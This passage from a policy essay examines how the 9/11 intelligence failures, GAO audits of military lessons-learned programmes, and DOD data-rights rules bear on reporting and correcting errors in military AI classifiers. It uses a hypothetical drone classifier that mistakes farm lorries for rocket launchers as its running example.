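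In August 2001, one of the Cole agents read the request to find Mihdhar and asked to join the search. An analyst at FBI headquarters told him that the wall barred him from joining and that he had to destroy his copy. He replied that "someday someone will die". The Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already approved passing its information to him.

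Even if the agencies had read the rules correctly, it would have been unclear who was responsible for putting the information together. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told the Commission that everyone involved was responsible for making the case work. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others did. CIA desk officers covered regions rather than following individuals throughout a case, so when Mihdhar left Southeast Asia, the people who had been watching him stopped paying attention to him. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient with no attending physician.

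The written rules do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because the FBI shared threat information widely in December 1999 under the same laws and classification system as in 2001. After arrests in Jordan and the capture of a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border, it sent reports even to local police and airport managers who had never seen such reports. Officials were frightened, the arrests were on the evening news, and sharing now seemed the safer choice. The wide sharing stopped within weeks. Even while it lasted it was incomplete, and the CIA learned about Mihdhar's visa in the same period without telling the FBI.

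### How much would sharing have changed?

The Commission recognized that the events leading to the attacks were easier to piece together in 2004 than they would have been in 2001. It cited Roberta Wohlstetter, whose study of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor concluded that the important signals become clear only after the disaster. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism.

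This objection is strong in the case of the Phoenix memo. Its author was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft, and the Commission did not believe that acting on the memo would have exposed the plot. The objection is weaker for Hazmi and Mihdhar, because the CIA had identified them as suspicious before they reached the United States. The analyst who found the old cable recognized its importance at once, although by August 2001 she was searching for that kind of information, unlike the officers who opened it in March 2000.

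Sharing information might not have stopped the attacks. The Commission thought that watchlisting Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar probably would not have been enough, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It also thought that detaining them could have derailed the plot. These judgments are compatible if timing matters, because turning the men away in January 2000 would have left al-Qaeda 20 months to replace them, while an arrest in late August 2001 would have left it less than three weeks.

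Some scholars place the main failure elsewhere. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argued in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the CIA and FBI had not adapted their structures, cultures and incentives after the Cold War, and that this led to the individual mistakes. If she is right, telling officials to share information will achieve little until sharing helps their careers. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, argued in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) that the agencies had warned policymakers about al-Qaeda well before the attacks and that the reorganisation afterwards was misguided. If so, better sharing might have produced a clearer warning that leaders would still not have acted on.

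The 9/11 Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and the failure to share information belongs mostly under management. The Commission accepted that Presidents Clinton and Bush both knew bin Laden was dangerous, but it doubted that they understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon.

### The tapes that corrected the military's account

The Commission had firmer evidence about the morning of the attacks because air traffic controllers and air defence staff had been talking on recorded lines. It needed two subpoenas to get the recordings. Waterman (2003), in *9/11 panel issues first subpoena, to FAA*, reported that the Commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 15 October because of "serious deficiencies" in the documents the agency had handed over. The Commission subpoenaed DOD three weeks later. Its *Statement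 by the 9-11 Commission* (2003) said that officials had given assurances that they had produced all the requested records of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), but investigators then found that important ones were missing.

In May 2003, NORAD officials testified about when the FAA told them of the hijackings. The 9/11 Commission checked their testimony against tapes, logs and radar data.

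| Event | Testimony in May 2003 | Tapes and logs |
|---|---|---|
| American 77, which hit the Pentagon at 9:37 | The FAA reported the hijacking at 9:24, about 14 minutes earlier | The FAA never reported a hijacking. At 9:34 it mentioned that the flight was lost, and only because an air defender had rung about another aircraft |
| United 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 | The FAA reported the hijacking at 9:16, 47 minutes earlier | At 9:16 the flight was proceeding normally. The air defenders first heard of the hijacking at 10:07 |
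| Fighters taking off from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia | They were responding to American 77, United 93 or both | They were responding to a false report that American 11 was heading for Washington. It had hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 |

The false account made the air defences look better informed than they were. It also hid the fact that the FAA and the military could not reliably tell each other which aircraft were missing, a failure that needed fixing.

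*Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* (Zinser, 2006) traced the 9:24 error to an FAA executive who compiled a chronology a week after the attacks. The executive mistook a log entry about American 11 for one about American 77 and did not check the aircraft's tail number. The FAA repeated the mistake on its website and then in its written answer to the Commission. Zinser, the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly made false statements. beSpacific's *DOD IG Review of Inaccurate 9/11 Related Testimony by FAA and DOD* quotes the Pentagon's inspector general, who reached the same conclusion about DOD and attributed its inaccurate testimony to a lack of "capabilities and thoroughness" in reconstructing events.

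NORAD had the means to testify accurately. oredigger61's *9-11*, a blog post by Miles Kara, a former member of the Commission's staff, reports that the air defence sector's tapes had been locked away as evidence and that nobody ordered their release before the testimony. Nobody at NORAD asked the FAA for its tapes either. For 20 months, the military held recordings that contradicted its own account, and locking them away for protection helped to keep its staff from listening to them. According to the DoD Inspector General, DOD told the Commission in March 2004 that the testimony had been inaccurate.

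On the day of the attacks, the manager of the FAA's New York air traffic centre taped six controllers describing what they had seen. Their union had agreed on condition that he destroy the tape once they had given written statements. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that another manager, who had also promised the union he would get rid of the tape, crushed the cassette, cut up the tape and dropped the pieces in bins around the building. He did this even though an email had told both managers to keep all records from that day. The inspector general did not accuse either manager of a cover-up and accepted that the controllers might never have spoken on tape without the promise. An armed force that wants frank reports from AI operators faces the same difficulty, because a promise to protect witnesses can conflict with a duty to keep evidence.

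### Reform, and the reaction to leaks

The Commission wanted to replace "need to know" with a culture of "need to share". It proposed that whoever writes an intelligence report should keep the sources and methods separate from the information itself, so that many more people could read the information. Agencies would keep their own databases but let other agencies search them, with an audit trail of who had looked at what. The Commission thought the technology already existed and only the rules were missing.

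Congress adopted many of the Commission's recommendations in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies, gave the new National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law, and required the President to build an "Information Sharing Environment", a set of common rules and systems for terrorism information. GAO put terrorism information sharing on its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and removed it in February 2017, citing significant progress. By then agencies had completed 13 of the 16 objectives in the government's information-sharing plan.

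The unfinished objectives matter most for a case like Hazmi's. GAO's *Action Needed to Further Develop the Information Sharing Environment* (2023) lists them as common labels for data, a shared way of verifying users' identities and access rights, and automatic rules for finding and opening records in other agencies' systems. An analyst would need all three to come across a cable that nobody had thought to send her. The programme's manager resigned in 2017 and had no successor when GAO reported. Agencies ran some pilot projects, but nobody assessed whether these advanced the objectives. A 2020 law had made it unclear who should fill the post, because it barred the President from delegating the programme to the Director of National Intelligence but left that director to appoint its manager. GAO finished its audit in November 2022, then waited about six months for the director's office to check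 the report for sensitive information.

Leaks later pushed agencies to restrict access to information. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables that she had copied from a military network. The State Department then cut that network's access to its cable database. A presidential order in 2011 told agencies to guard their classified networks against insiders, and a 2012 national strategy covered "safeguarding" information as well as sharing it. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 from inside the NSA strengthened the case for restriction.

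Manning's case shows that "need to know" guarded against a real danger. It is weaker evidence against the Commission's design, which would have recorded every query and controlled access to each piece of data rather than to the whole network. Those records should reveal one analyst copying a quarter of a million cables, if somebody checks them.

### How far the findings apply to AI failures

The Commission studied a handful of clues about one plot. Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles mattered because of its connection to a few other facts, and one missed hand-off could hide that connection completely. By contrast, a classifier that mistakes farm lorries for rocket launchers will keep making the same mistake, so an army that loses half the reports can still find the fault from the others, though later.

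The AI case is harder in another way. A rule to pass on anything important would have covered a man with links to al-Qaeda and a US visa, because those facts are alarming on their own. With AI, crews would have to report errors that seem trivial, such as a single mislabelled lorry.

Nobody can test whether a reasonable analyst would have noticed Hazmi in the summer of 2001. Hindsight is less of a problem with software, because an engineer who suspects a fault can rerun the classifier on saved frames and count the errors.

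The criticism of "need to know" applies almost unchanged to military AI incidents. The brigade with the lorry classifier can't know that the air force runs the same software under another name, just as the CIA's officers didn't know that Mukhtar was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Giving each model one identifier, whatever product contains it, would remove that obstacle with little effort. The incentives are similar too, because an officer can lose a career for sending classified video to the wrong recipient but is merely being careful if they send nothing.

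The 1978 surveillance law has no bearing on most battlefield software, but soldiers could easily exaggerate the limits on reporting incidents, as officials exaggerated that law's limits on sharing information. That exaggeration required only complicated rules and a penalty for sharing too much but none for sharing too little. An army could test for this by asking crews what they believe they may report and comparing their answers with the regulations.

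The Commission's proposal to remove sources and methods from reports works less well for AI incidents. When a human informant reports a plot, the most sensitive part is often the informant's identity, which a writer can leave out. In a report on a faulty classifier, the sensitive part is the fault. Knowing that the classifier misses launchers under netting would help an enemy even if the report named no unit, place or date. Such a report has to go to everyone who uses or repairs the software and to few others, so an army needs an accurate list of those people.

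Somebody also has to know what to look for. The Commission noted that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never drawn up a list of warning signs for an attack using aircraft, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets, so nobody was watching for reports like the Phoenix memo or the news from Minnesota. Before an army fields a classifier, its engineers can list the signs of the failures they expect and name an officer to watch for them. They cannot list failures they have not imagined, but changes in operators' behaviour may reveal them. For example, if crews begin to overrule the launcher label twice as often as they did last month, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows what.

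## Why do lessons-learned systems fail to stop mistakes from recurring?

Armed forces already have a channel for passing on what went wrong. After an exercise or operation, a unit writes an after-action report. A lessons-learned office collects these reports, looks for problems other units could avoid, and tries to get them fixed. An army with a faulty classifier would probably send its crews' complaints through this channel, because soldiers already know about it. American auditors have examined the channel repeatedly since the 1980s and keep finding units repeating mistakes that had already been recorded.

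### From a report to a checked correction

DOD set up its joint programme in 2000. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. In the lorry example, discovery is the brigade's report that the classifier labels pipe-carrying lorries as rocket launchers. Validation means confirming that the problem is real and matters beyond one brigade. Resolution requires an office with enough authority and money to have the manufacturer retrain the software. Evaluation means testing the new version in the field, and dissemination means sharing the result with everyone else who flies it. Units are supposed to record all of this in the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a shared database in use since 2006.

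A brigade that reports a problem has only identified a lesson. Under the joint rules, the problem becomes a lesson learned once someone has made a correction and performance has improved. NATO's lessons-learned handbook likewise distinguishes a "lesson identified" from a "lesson learned". People in the military often drop this distinction in everyday speech, so an officer who hears that the army "has the lesson" cannot tell whether anyone has fixed the problem.

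### What auditors found in 1995

GAO's *Military Training* (1995) is an audit of the programmes that the four services and the Joint Staff ran before the joint programme existed. Each had designed its own because DOD had no common policy.

| Programme | Staff | Reports collected | Looked for trends? | Checked that fixes worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | About 25 analysts | Reports from units and independent observers | Yes | Not formally, though it planned to |
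| Marine Corps | 4 | Under half of the required after-action reports | No | Required |
| Navy | 2 officers and a database manager | No debriefings, and no problem already on file | No | Not required |
| Air Force | 1 to 3 in each command | Varied: one command collected five lessons in 1991 | No | In two of the four commands GAO contacted |
| Joint Staff | 2 analysts and a contractor | Checked against the exercise schedule | No | Left to regional commanders, who seldom did |

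Marine Corps units failed to submit required reports because commanders did not press them to, and the lessons office sent reminders without normally checking who had complied. The Air Force command with five lessons blamed a lack of software. One of its own wings did not know that the command had a lessons programme and kept a separate database. That database included a case in which radar systems had identified friendly aircraft as hostile and disrupted an air strike. The case closely resembles a modern AI incident, but the record of it stayed inside the wing.

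Missing reports are fairly easy to detect. The Joint Staff compared the reports it received with its list of exercises, and a second Air Force command did something similar. An army could do the same for AI by comparing the drones' flight logs with the records that reach its engineers.

Storing reports in a database did not ensure that people read them. Another Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons and in 1994 received about one request a week from its units, which had to ask by post. A marine who had spent over a year in a headquarters knew of nobody there who had used the Marine Corps database. Navy staff said they had no time to search thousands of entries that nobody had ranked by importance.

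In 1993 an Air Force report on the US intervention in Somalia concluded that almost every problem the force met had been documented in earlier exercises and operations. It added: "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results." For instance, the Air Force sent a communications system to Somalia without qualified operators, as it had done in the Gulf in 1990 and 1991.

Some of this repetition may be unavoidable. Marine ground units trained at the Corps' main centre in California about once every two years, and by the next visit many of the marines would have been new. Unit after unit failed to clear a lane through a minefield, perhaps because the task is hard and every generation has to learn it. GAO could seldom tell whether a mistake was becoming more or less common, because only the Army analysed its reports over time.

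High turnover explains institutional problems less well. Joint Staff officials told GAO that poor training on the system for planning air and sea transport had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s. Regional commanders seldom used exercises to test whether earlier fixes had worked. Nobody required them to, and they had too little time to study old problems before planning the next exercise. The Joint Staff could also close a problem because senior officials judged it solved. GAO considered the lack of testing a major reason problems recurred.

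### The Army's friendly-fire figures

The Army had one clear success. Its analysts studied friendly-fire incidents between 1990 and 1993 at the National Training Center in Fort Irwin, California, and the Army drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents there then fell by more than 50 percent.

It is uncertain how much of the fall came from the plan. GAO measures the fall from the start of the plan in one place and from 1990 in another, and if 1990 is right, some of the improvement may have come before the plan. The 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 Americans, probably made crews more careful even without the plan. GAO had no comparison group to separate these causes.

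It is still the best evidence in the audit that analysing reports can change what units do, and conditions at Fort Irwin help explain it. Instruments and observers recorded what happened there, so the Army did not have to rely on each unit to admit its errors. Successive brigades fought at the same site, which let analysts compare them. The Army also had far more analysts than any other service.

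The Navy's lessons-learned database could not show how often a mistake recurred, because staff kept the collection tidy by screening out any lesson similar to one already there. If the Navy applied that rule to reports about an AI classifier, forty reports of mislabelled lorries would become one entry, and an engineer reading it could not tell whether the fault was common or rare. DOD accepted GAO's recommendation that the Navy keep all significant lessons.

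Even the Army was better at finding problems than at fixing them. GAO reported in 1993 that the Army lacked procedures for ranking its lessons and for tracking whether the changes they called for were made.

### A database that people worked around

JLLIS was meant to bring the scattered collections together. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) examined how well it did so for one subject, the use of private companies to supply forces on operations. DOD had spent billions of dollars on such companies in Iraq and Afghanistan.

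When auditors watched a demonstration of the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) in July 2014, it accepted only one search word at a time and rejected "operational contract support" as invalid. The abbreviation "OCS" produced 2,191 results, some of them about officer candidate school. At a minute each, a planner would have needed more than 36 hours to review them. Planners with a problem in the field are usually occasional users, and Joint Staff officials said that occasional users struggled to find things, unlike regular users such as doctrine writers.

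People therefore worked around the official system. US Central Command told GAO that it shared these lessons entirely through personal relationships, emails and telephone calls. The Army's Pacific command stored its lessons on a local site behind a firewall, and the Air Force's Pacific command kept its own on a classified site that was not working in July 2014.

Solutions, as well as problems, went unrecorded. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, US Pacific Command recorded in JLLIS that it had needed a single headquarters to coordinate contracts. It then wrote an instruction on how to set one up and held a rehearsal, but entered neither in the system. Another command with the same difficulty could have found a record of the problem there but not the solution.

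DOD's 2013 report on the subject concluded that outside inquiries, including a congressional commission and GAO's audits, had changed the department's practice more than its lessons-learned programme had. The report described many of the programme's lessons as too tactical to shape policy. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because outsiders can trace wasted money through contracts and invoices but have no similar records of a classifier's errors.

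GAO has since closed all five of its 2015 recommendations as implemented. In 2015, DOD created a single page for contractor lessons in JLLIS and a standard title format that serves as a label for entries. It published a manual on who should collect lessons in 2017 and dealt with the last recommendation, on training, in November 2024, more than nine years after the audit. These are improvements, but GAO closed the recommendations on the basis of instructions, courses and web pages. Its grounds include no count of how many people now find a lesson in JLLIS and act on it, so the programme's own evaluation phase is still missing.

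Later audits suggest that not everyone used the better system. A GAO review of the training that DOD gave Ukrainian forces found that DOD organisations had not consistently recorded their observations in JLLIS, although policy required it. DOD agreed with GAO's recommendation to make sure they did.

The problem is starker on ships, because a fire is hard to overlook. A 2019 Naval Safety Command study, reported by The Maritime Executive, found that 92 percent of reported fires were missing from the Navy's official reporting system. People had recorded them in other databases, and some complained that the official one was slow and cumbersome. According to GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023), the Navy had lost lessons over time because it had no consistent process for collecting, analysing and sharing them. The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendations. If sailors do not enter fires in the proper system,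 few operators will enter near misses, such as a lorry that they recognised in time.

### Lessons passed on by telephone

The F-35 fighter is the closest of these cases to shared AI software, since the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly versions of it. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2018) found that the Marine Corps recorded its operational lessons on its own website, and that Marine officials relied on personal relationships, such as phone calls to colleagues, to share them with the other services. The Marines had begun stationing the aircraft in Japan in 2017, and the other two services planned to send theirs to the Pacific too.

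DOD agreed in 2018 to share the lessons formally and later said it would finish a database in 2020. By the summer of 2022, officials were telling GAO that people within DOD disagreed over who should have authority for the database. GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

DOD explained that each service had a good system that members of the other services could already access, but most did not know how. In practice, those people had no access, and permission to share would not have changed that. The brigade and the air force in the lorry example would be worse off, since neither knows that the other runs the same software.

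### Theories of why organisations do not learn

The audits describe the same symptoms over more than twenty years, which suggests a cause deeper than poor software. *Organizational Learning* (1988), a research review by Barbara Levitt and James March, offers one explanation. It argues that organisations learn by turning conclusions from experience into routines, such as procedures, training and technology, that guide whoever holds the job. If this is right, a database can grow for years without the organisation learning anything from it, because filing a report does not change a routine.

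Levitt and March also noted that people tend to retrieve what they have used often or recently, or what is close at hand. This suggests that people are more likely to call a colleague than to search JLLIS.

Two of their other ideas apply directly to AI. In a "competency trap", an organisation becomes so practised with an inferior method that it never gains enough experience of a better one. Crews who grow skilled at ignoring false launcher labels have less and less reason to demand a better classifier. In "superstitious learning", people credit their own actions with a result that had another cause. Anyone interpreting the Army's friendly-fire figures risks this mistake, and the same risk will arise whenever an army retrains a model and moves to different terrain in the same month.

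Rare disasters, unlike a classifier's everyday errors, leave very little evidence. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how some organisations respond by studying one event in great detail, while others treat near misses and imagined events as if they were experience. Both methods leave room for disagreement. When a pilot avoids a collision, an airline can conclude that its flights are dangerous or that its safeguards work. When an operator overrules a classifier's "launcher" label and spares a farmer, the officer who bought the classifier will probably say that human oversight worked, which is true even though the classifier failed.

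March and his co-authors also distinguished reliable learning, in which everyone shares the same interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation is correct. In 1991, Patriot officials shared the mistaken interpretation that no crew would run a battery for very long. Meetings are good at producing such agreement, but correcting it usually takes data from outside the meeting.

The political scientist Scott Sagan added motive to this account. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined accidents and near-accidents involving US nuclear weapons to compare two schools of thought. One held that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology safely, partly by learning from their mistakes. The other, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Sagan thought the history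 of nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's view better.

Sagan gave several reasons why military organisations learn badly. The causes of an accident are often unclear, so the people involved can choose the explanation that protects them, and blaming an operator is usually cheaper than redesigning a system. Units that expect punishment hide their errors, and secrecy keeps the errors they do admit from others who could learn from them. Sagan reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana broke safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When the Air Force investigated after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out.

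Sagan had placed Todd La Porte's research on aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the optimistic school. La Porte objected that his group had only described how a few organisations achieve high reliability and had never promised that others could. Sagan's cases also come from nuclear units, where secrecy was extreme and a mistake could end a career, so an ordinary drone brigade may hide less than they suggest.

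GAO's auditors mostly heard more ordinary explanations, such as missing software, untrained users and too few staff. For the databases they examined, the evidence supports these explanations better than it supports concealment. But auditors who ask why a database is incomplete are unlikely to hear about mistakes that a unit has covered up. One finding in the 1995 audit does fit Sagan's account. The Navy kept the results of ships' after-action debriefings out of its lessons database because they concerned the crews' performance. This may have kept the discussions frank, but it also denied other ships a record of what had gone wrong.

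### Evidence from Britain and NATO

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) missed a pattern in its own records, with fatal results. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably when leaked fuel touched a hot-air duct, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the government appointed to investigate, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that aircraft across the fleet had leaked fuel and hot air before, but people had treated each leak as a one-off and rarely looked for what the leaks had in common. In his view, a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a wake-up call. The RAF knew about these events but had no one whose job was to consider them together.

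NATO has a lessons-learned centre in Lisbon and its own database. For *NATO's Lessons in Crisis* (2018), the political scientist Heidi Hardt questioned 120 senior NATO officials and found that many avoided these official channels when the subject was a strategic mistake, because they thought reporting one was risky. Instead, they passed on what they knew through personal contacts, private notes and crisis simulations. Her subjects were ambassadors and senior officers discussing whole operations, so the finding may not apply to a drone operator with a software complaint. But it suggests that an official database can discourage the reports it needs most, and that this problem is not limited to the United States.

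### Do commanders learn what matters anyway?

In 1995, staff from the Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Joint Staff acknowledged to auditors that they did not routinely look for trends, but said leaders learned about the biggest problems at conferences, in meetings and while planning exercises. Twenty years later, Joint Staff officials told GAO that so few people dealt with contractor lessons that they preferred to talk to one another.

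A colleague on the telephone can answer questions and explain what the official version leaves out, and if Hardt is right, people may give their most honest accounts of failure in conversation. Calling may also be much faster. The joint rules gave commands 45 days after an exercise to enter their main lessons in JLLIS, but an official at US European Command said that the command's own review before submission could take a year or more.

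GAO said that the same problems kept recurring and that military staff change jobs every few years, taking their knowledge with them. Hardt saw the same weakness in NATO, where a few people held the critical knowledge. Information did not always spread even within small groups. In 2015, one regional command was struggling to write a policy for the contractor-tracking system, although two others had already written theirs.

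Joint Staff officials told auditors that the problem with the transport-planning system had appeared in almost every exercise for a decade. Their awareness is what the defence of informal learning would predict, but the problem remained unsolved. Better records would not have helped much, because officials already knew about it. No one was required to fix the problem and then prove that the fix had worked.

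Informal learning can also miss a change in an AI system's error rate. People repeat dramatic stories, and news of a strike on a farmer's lorry would reach every headquarters within a day. They are unlikely to repeat that labelling errors have risen from 2 in 100 to 12, and an operator who sees a dozen launcher labels on a shift may not notice the rise, so someone has to count the errors.

### What a free-text lesson leaves out

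Suppose the brigade does everything right and files this entry: "Classifier often labels flatbed lorries as rocket launchers. Operators should confirm by eye." Another crew can use that at once, but an engineer can do very little with it because it lacks the software version, the video frame and any count of correct labels. "Often" could also mean three times in a week or three times in an hour.

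The advice also addresses the wrong part of the system. The brigade can change what its operators do but not the model, so it recommends changes for the operators. A lessons office that receives such an entry may well send it to the training staff and close it once they add a slide to a course.

Soldiers will describe the same fault in different words. One writes "lorry", another "flatbed" and a third "false launcher call", while the air force uses its own product name. An analyst searching the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) as it was in 2014 would have had to guess every term. Today's language models remove most of that difficulty by grouping reports by meaning, but they cannot recover an image frame that nobody attached.

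Lessons about software also go out of date faster than lessons about people. The Marine Corps' advice to rehearse before crossing a minefield will hold for decades, but the advice about lorries may be wrong after the next update. If the new version labels launchers correctly, a crew that has learned to dismiss the label on anything resembling a flatbed may ignore a real launcher. Every entry about a model should therefore list the version it applies to, and someone should review the entry whenever the model is updated.

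An army can do better by turning the lesson into a test. It saves the frames of mislabelled lorries, confirms what each vehicle was and runs every new version of the classifier on them before release. This is a routine in Levitt and March's sense, since it works even if nobody reads the database. It also speeds up part of the evaluation phase, because an engineer can rerun a few hundred frames in minutes, while a commander who wants to know whether marines have become better at crossing minefields has to wait for another exercise.

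If the manufacturer trains on the frames used in such a test, the classifier can pass without learning anything about lorries in general, so the army should withhold some frames from the manufacturer. The army must also still check the classifier in any new terrain.

Operators' accounts are still useful for information that a log of labels doesn't contain, such as how long a Patriot crew leaves its computer on. A workable form could ask the operator for a sentence or two, while the ground station automatically attaches the frame, software version and label. That would take less time than the portal the Navy's sailors were avoiding.

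## Who holds the data when a company supplies the AI?

A ground station can attach the frame, software version and label to an operator's report only if the army is allowed to copy all three. When a company built the software, this depends on data rights, the contract terms that set out who may see, keep and use the data a system produces.

American law has no single rule on who holds the data. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the government usually obtains a licence to use a company's intellectual property. The licence's scope depends on who paid for the development, whether the product is commercial and what the data are for. DOD buys some of its most advanced AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal purchasing regulations. These agreements attract companies that seldom work for the government, but they do not always include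 the standard protective clauses, so officials have to decide which protections to write in.

A broad right to data can be worthless if the contractor never hands the data over. Contractors' lawyers point out in Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* that American rules treat a database separately from the software that uses it, and that DOD can use its right to a database only if the contractor delivers the database. If a log of labels counts as a database, an army could have broad rights to a log on the manufacturer's servers and never see it.

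### One log file on its way to the manufacturer

Suppose the brigade also fits the lorry classifier to its armoured vehicles. A vehicle's camera picks up a farmer's lorry loaded with pipes, the software labels it a rocket launcher, and the vehicle's commander overrules the label. The onboard computer logs the camera frame, time, position, software version, label and commander's decision. The engineers who could correct the error work for the manufacturer, in another country.

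A vehicle's data may not reach the brigade's own engineers in a form they can use. If the vehicle's computer saves the data in a format that only the manufacturer's software can open, the engineers can copy the file but not read it. The vehicle may also lack an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. A soldier then has to carry the file to the brigade's network on a disk, which is unlikely to happen on a busy day.

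The brigade stores the file on a secret network because the frame shows where the vehicle was and what its crew was watching. The manufacturer's engineers work on an ordinary network, and the file's classification may keep it from reaching them. An officer could remove the position and release the rest, but a cautious officer will leave the file where it is if the classification guide does not mention AI logs.

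Even if the officer releases the file, the contract may have no provision for sending operational data to the manufacturer. Or it may let the manufacturer use the file but grant the company sole rights to whatever it produces from that data, including the corrected labels. The army could not then share those labels with the air force, which runs the same classifier, or with a rival company that offers to build a better one.

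The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran into this last obstacle when it used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials told GAO that they could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained the necessary rights when they awarded the contract. A buyer can get such rights more cheaply while several companies are competing for the work, because afterwards only one company can sell them.

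### What the Defense Innovation Board found

*Building a DoD Data Economy*, published by the Defense Innovation Board in January 2024, describes real obstacles like the others on the file's route. The board is a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, chaired at the time by Michael Bloomberg. Over 90 days it consulted almost 100 people responsible for data across the services, regional commands and defence agencies. It also heard from technology companies, arms manufacturers, start-ups and universities.

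The board concluded that the main obstacle to using data was getting access to it. Units and services ran their own systems, many without APIs, and people often depended on personal contacts to get the data they needed. Classification guidance was missing, full of errors or at odds with the department's own. Staff also worried more about protecting systems than about using the data in them. One service member described airmen who had written useful apps but went back to pen and paper after the cyber security staff asked, "What if the Russians get into the database?"

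The board reported that the quickest way to combine data from different networks was still to copy them onto hard drives or DVDs, and that the US Postal Service was sometimes the fastest way to move large amounts. Its source was one anonymous interview, but the claim is easy to believe because a day of the brigade's drone video would take 25 days to send over a slow radio link.

Companies had little reason to share data. DOD's agreements with them were inconsistent and rarely rewarded it, and a manufacturer that kept its system closed could expect to win the later work of maintaining and upgrading it. The board found this understandable, because a company may get only one chance in a generation to sell a new aircraft or vehicle.

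The study gathered informed opinions and measured very little. It does not count the systems that lacked APIs or the data requests that failed. Most of the people consulted inside DOD worked with data, so they were likely to think the department neglected it. The companies also had a financial interest, because the board proposed paying them to share data.

### Why the data decrees did little

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had already tried to solve the problem in May 2021, when she issued five "data decrees" in her memo *Creating Data Advantage*. They required the department to share data as widely as possible, list them in a common catalogue and make them available through automatic interfaces (APIs). The Defense Innovation Board found that the department had centralised some of its data management as a result, but that too many systems used by units in the field still had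 no APIs.

One reason was that the department's guidance described the goal but gave no technical instructions for reaching it. Another was that the new chief data officers had little power, because each programme office still controlled its own data. The Navy had been without a full-time chief data officer since it abolished the post in early 2023. Hicks took more than two years to begin routinely using data to check her senior staff's performance.

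DOD had published strategies on data, information sharing or AI in 2003, 2007, 2018, 2020 and 2023, and the board wrote that it "does not need more data strategies". The board wanted Congress to require clear data rights in every agreement with a supplier. Internal orders to share data cannot solve this problem, since a programme office cannot share data that its contract does not entitle it to. The board also urged DOD to replace "need to know" with a "responsibility to provide", twenty years after the 9/11 Commission had proposed much the same change.

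In August 2025 DOD gave its buyers more advice, in a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for AI companies' lawyers, DOD usually seeks rights to the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people on it. Those rights do not normally cover upgrades. This limit matters more for a classifier than for a truck, because retraining the model for new terrain is an upgrade, and retraining is also the main way to correct a fault.

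In June 2022 DOD assigned its AI office and two other offices to develop a toolkit for buyers, with standard clauses on data rights and performance monitoring. GAO reported that the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

### Thirteen purchases

GAO's review shows how agencies managed without such help. It studied 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were at DOD:

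- Project Maven, which looks for possible targets in images
- Cyclops, a targeting aid for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle
- Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot

GAO chose these four AI activities for variety from a classified list of more than 200, so they cannot show how common any problem is.

Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. None of the agencies had a policy requiring them to record what they learned, and they did not do so systematically. FEMA's staff noticed that the damage model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they told the vendor. They also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions it had not been trained on. But they did not document the dwelling problem, so a colleague using the same contract after a flood in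 another state could not have looked it up. FEMA renewed the arrangement for another year and has since retired the system.

DOD accepted GAO's recommendation to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a government-wide repository. The recommendation covers purchasing, so it would not require a brigade to report that an AI system had mislabelled a lorry. It could still help indirectly if one programme finds a contract clause that secures log files in a format other than the manufacturer's own, and the next programme copies it.

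### Project Maven's contracts

Maven is the best public example of a programme that learned this way. DOD started it in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. Officials told GAO that the department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors to account for the weekly deliveries the project relied on. If a contract requires only an updated model, a vendor can fulfil it with one that makes more mistakes than the last.

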